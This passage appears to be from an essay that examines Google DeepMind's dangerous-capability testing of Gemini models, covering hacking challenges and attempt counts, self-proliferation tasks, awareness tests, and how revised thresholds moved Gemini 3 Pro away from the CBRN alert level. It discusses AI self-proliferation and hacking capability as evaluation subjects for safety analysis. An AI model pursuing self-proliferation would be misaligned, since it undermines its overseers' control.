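The evidence that Gemini improved is strong. Scores rose on the self-proliferation milestones, on RE-Bench and on several awareness challenges, and changes in testing explain only part of the rise. The hacking tests show how large the effect of such changes can be. In the newer set of hacking challenges, a model needs only one successful attempt to solve a challenge. Google DeepMind gave the Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge, 2.5 Pro 100 and 3 Pro 75. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with ten attempts and 87% of the time with 100, so some of the improvement from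 2.0 to 2.5 could have come from extra attempts. Extra attempts can't explain the rise from six to 11 hard challenges solved between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, because 3 Pro had fewer attempts, although it also had better tools.

Some of the hacking tests became too easy. The exercises from the March 2024 study could not distinguish Gemini 2.0 from 2.5 because they were either too easy or too hard, and Google DeepMind had retired them by the time it tested Gemini 3 Pro.

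When Google last published scores for the self-proliferation tasks, no Gemini or Gemma model had completed any of them. Recent models could probably complete some, but Google has not said that this is why it has published no scores since, so the missing scores are not evidence that Gemini mastered the tasks.

How close a model is to a danger level depends on where Google sets that level as well as on what the model can do. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025. Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored significantly higher on a set of biology questions. Google had updated its framework in between, and Google DeepMind described the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company had also concluded, after further analysis, that Deep Think had never reached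 the critical level. The update may well have improved the framework, but it moved Gemini 3 Pro further from an official danger level without making the model less capable.

For self-proliferation, Google has had no official danger level since February 2025, so its thresholds can't show how near Gemini is to one.
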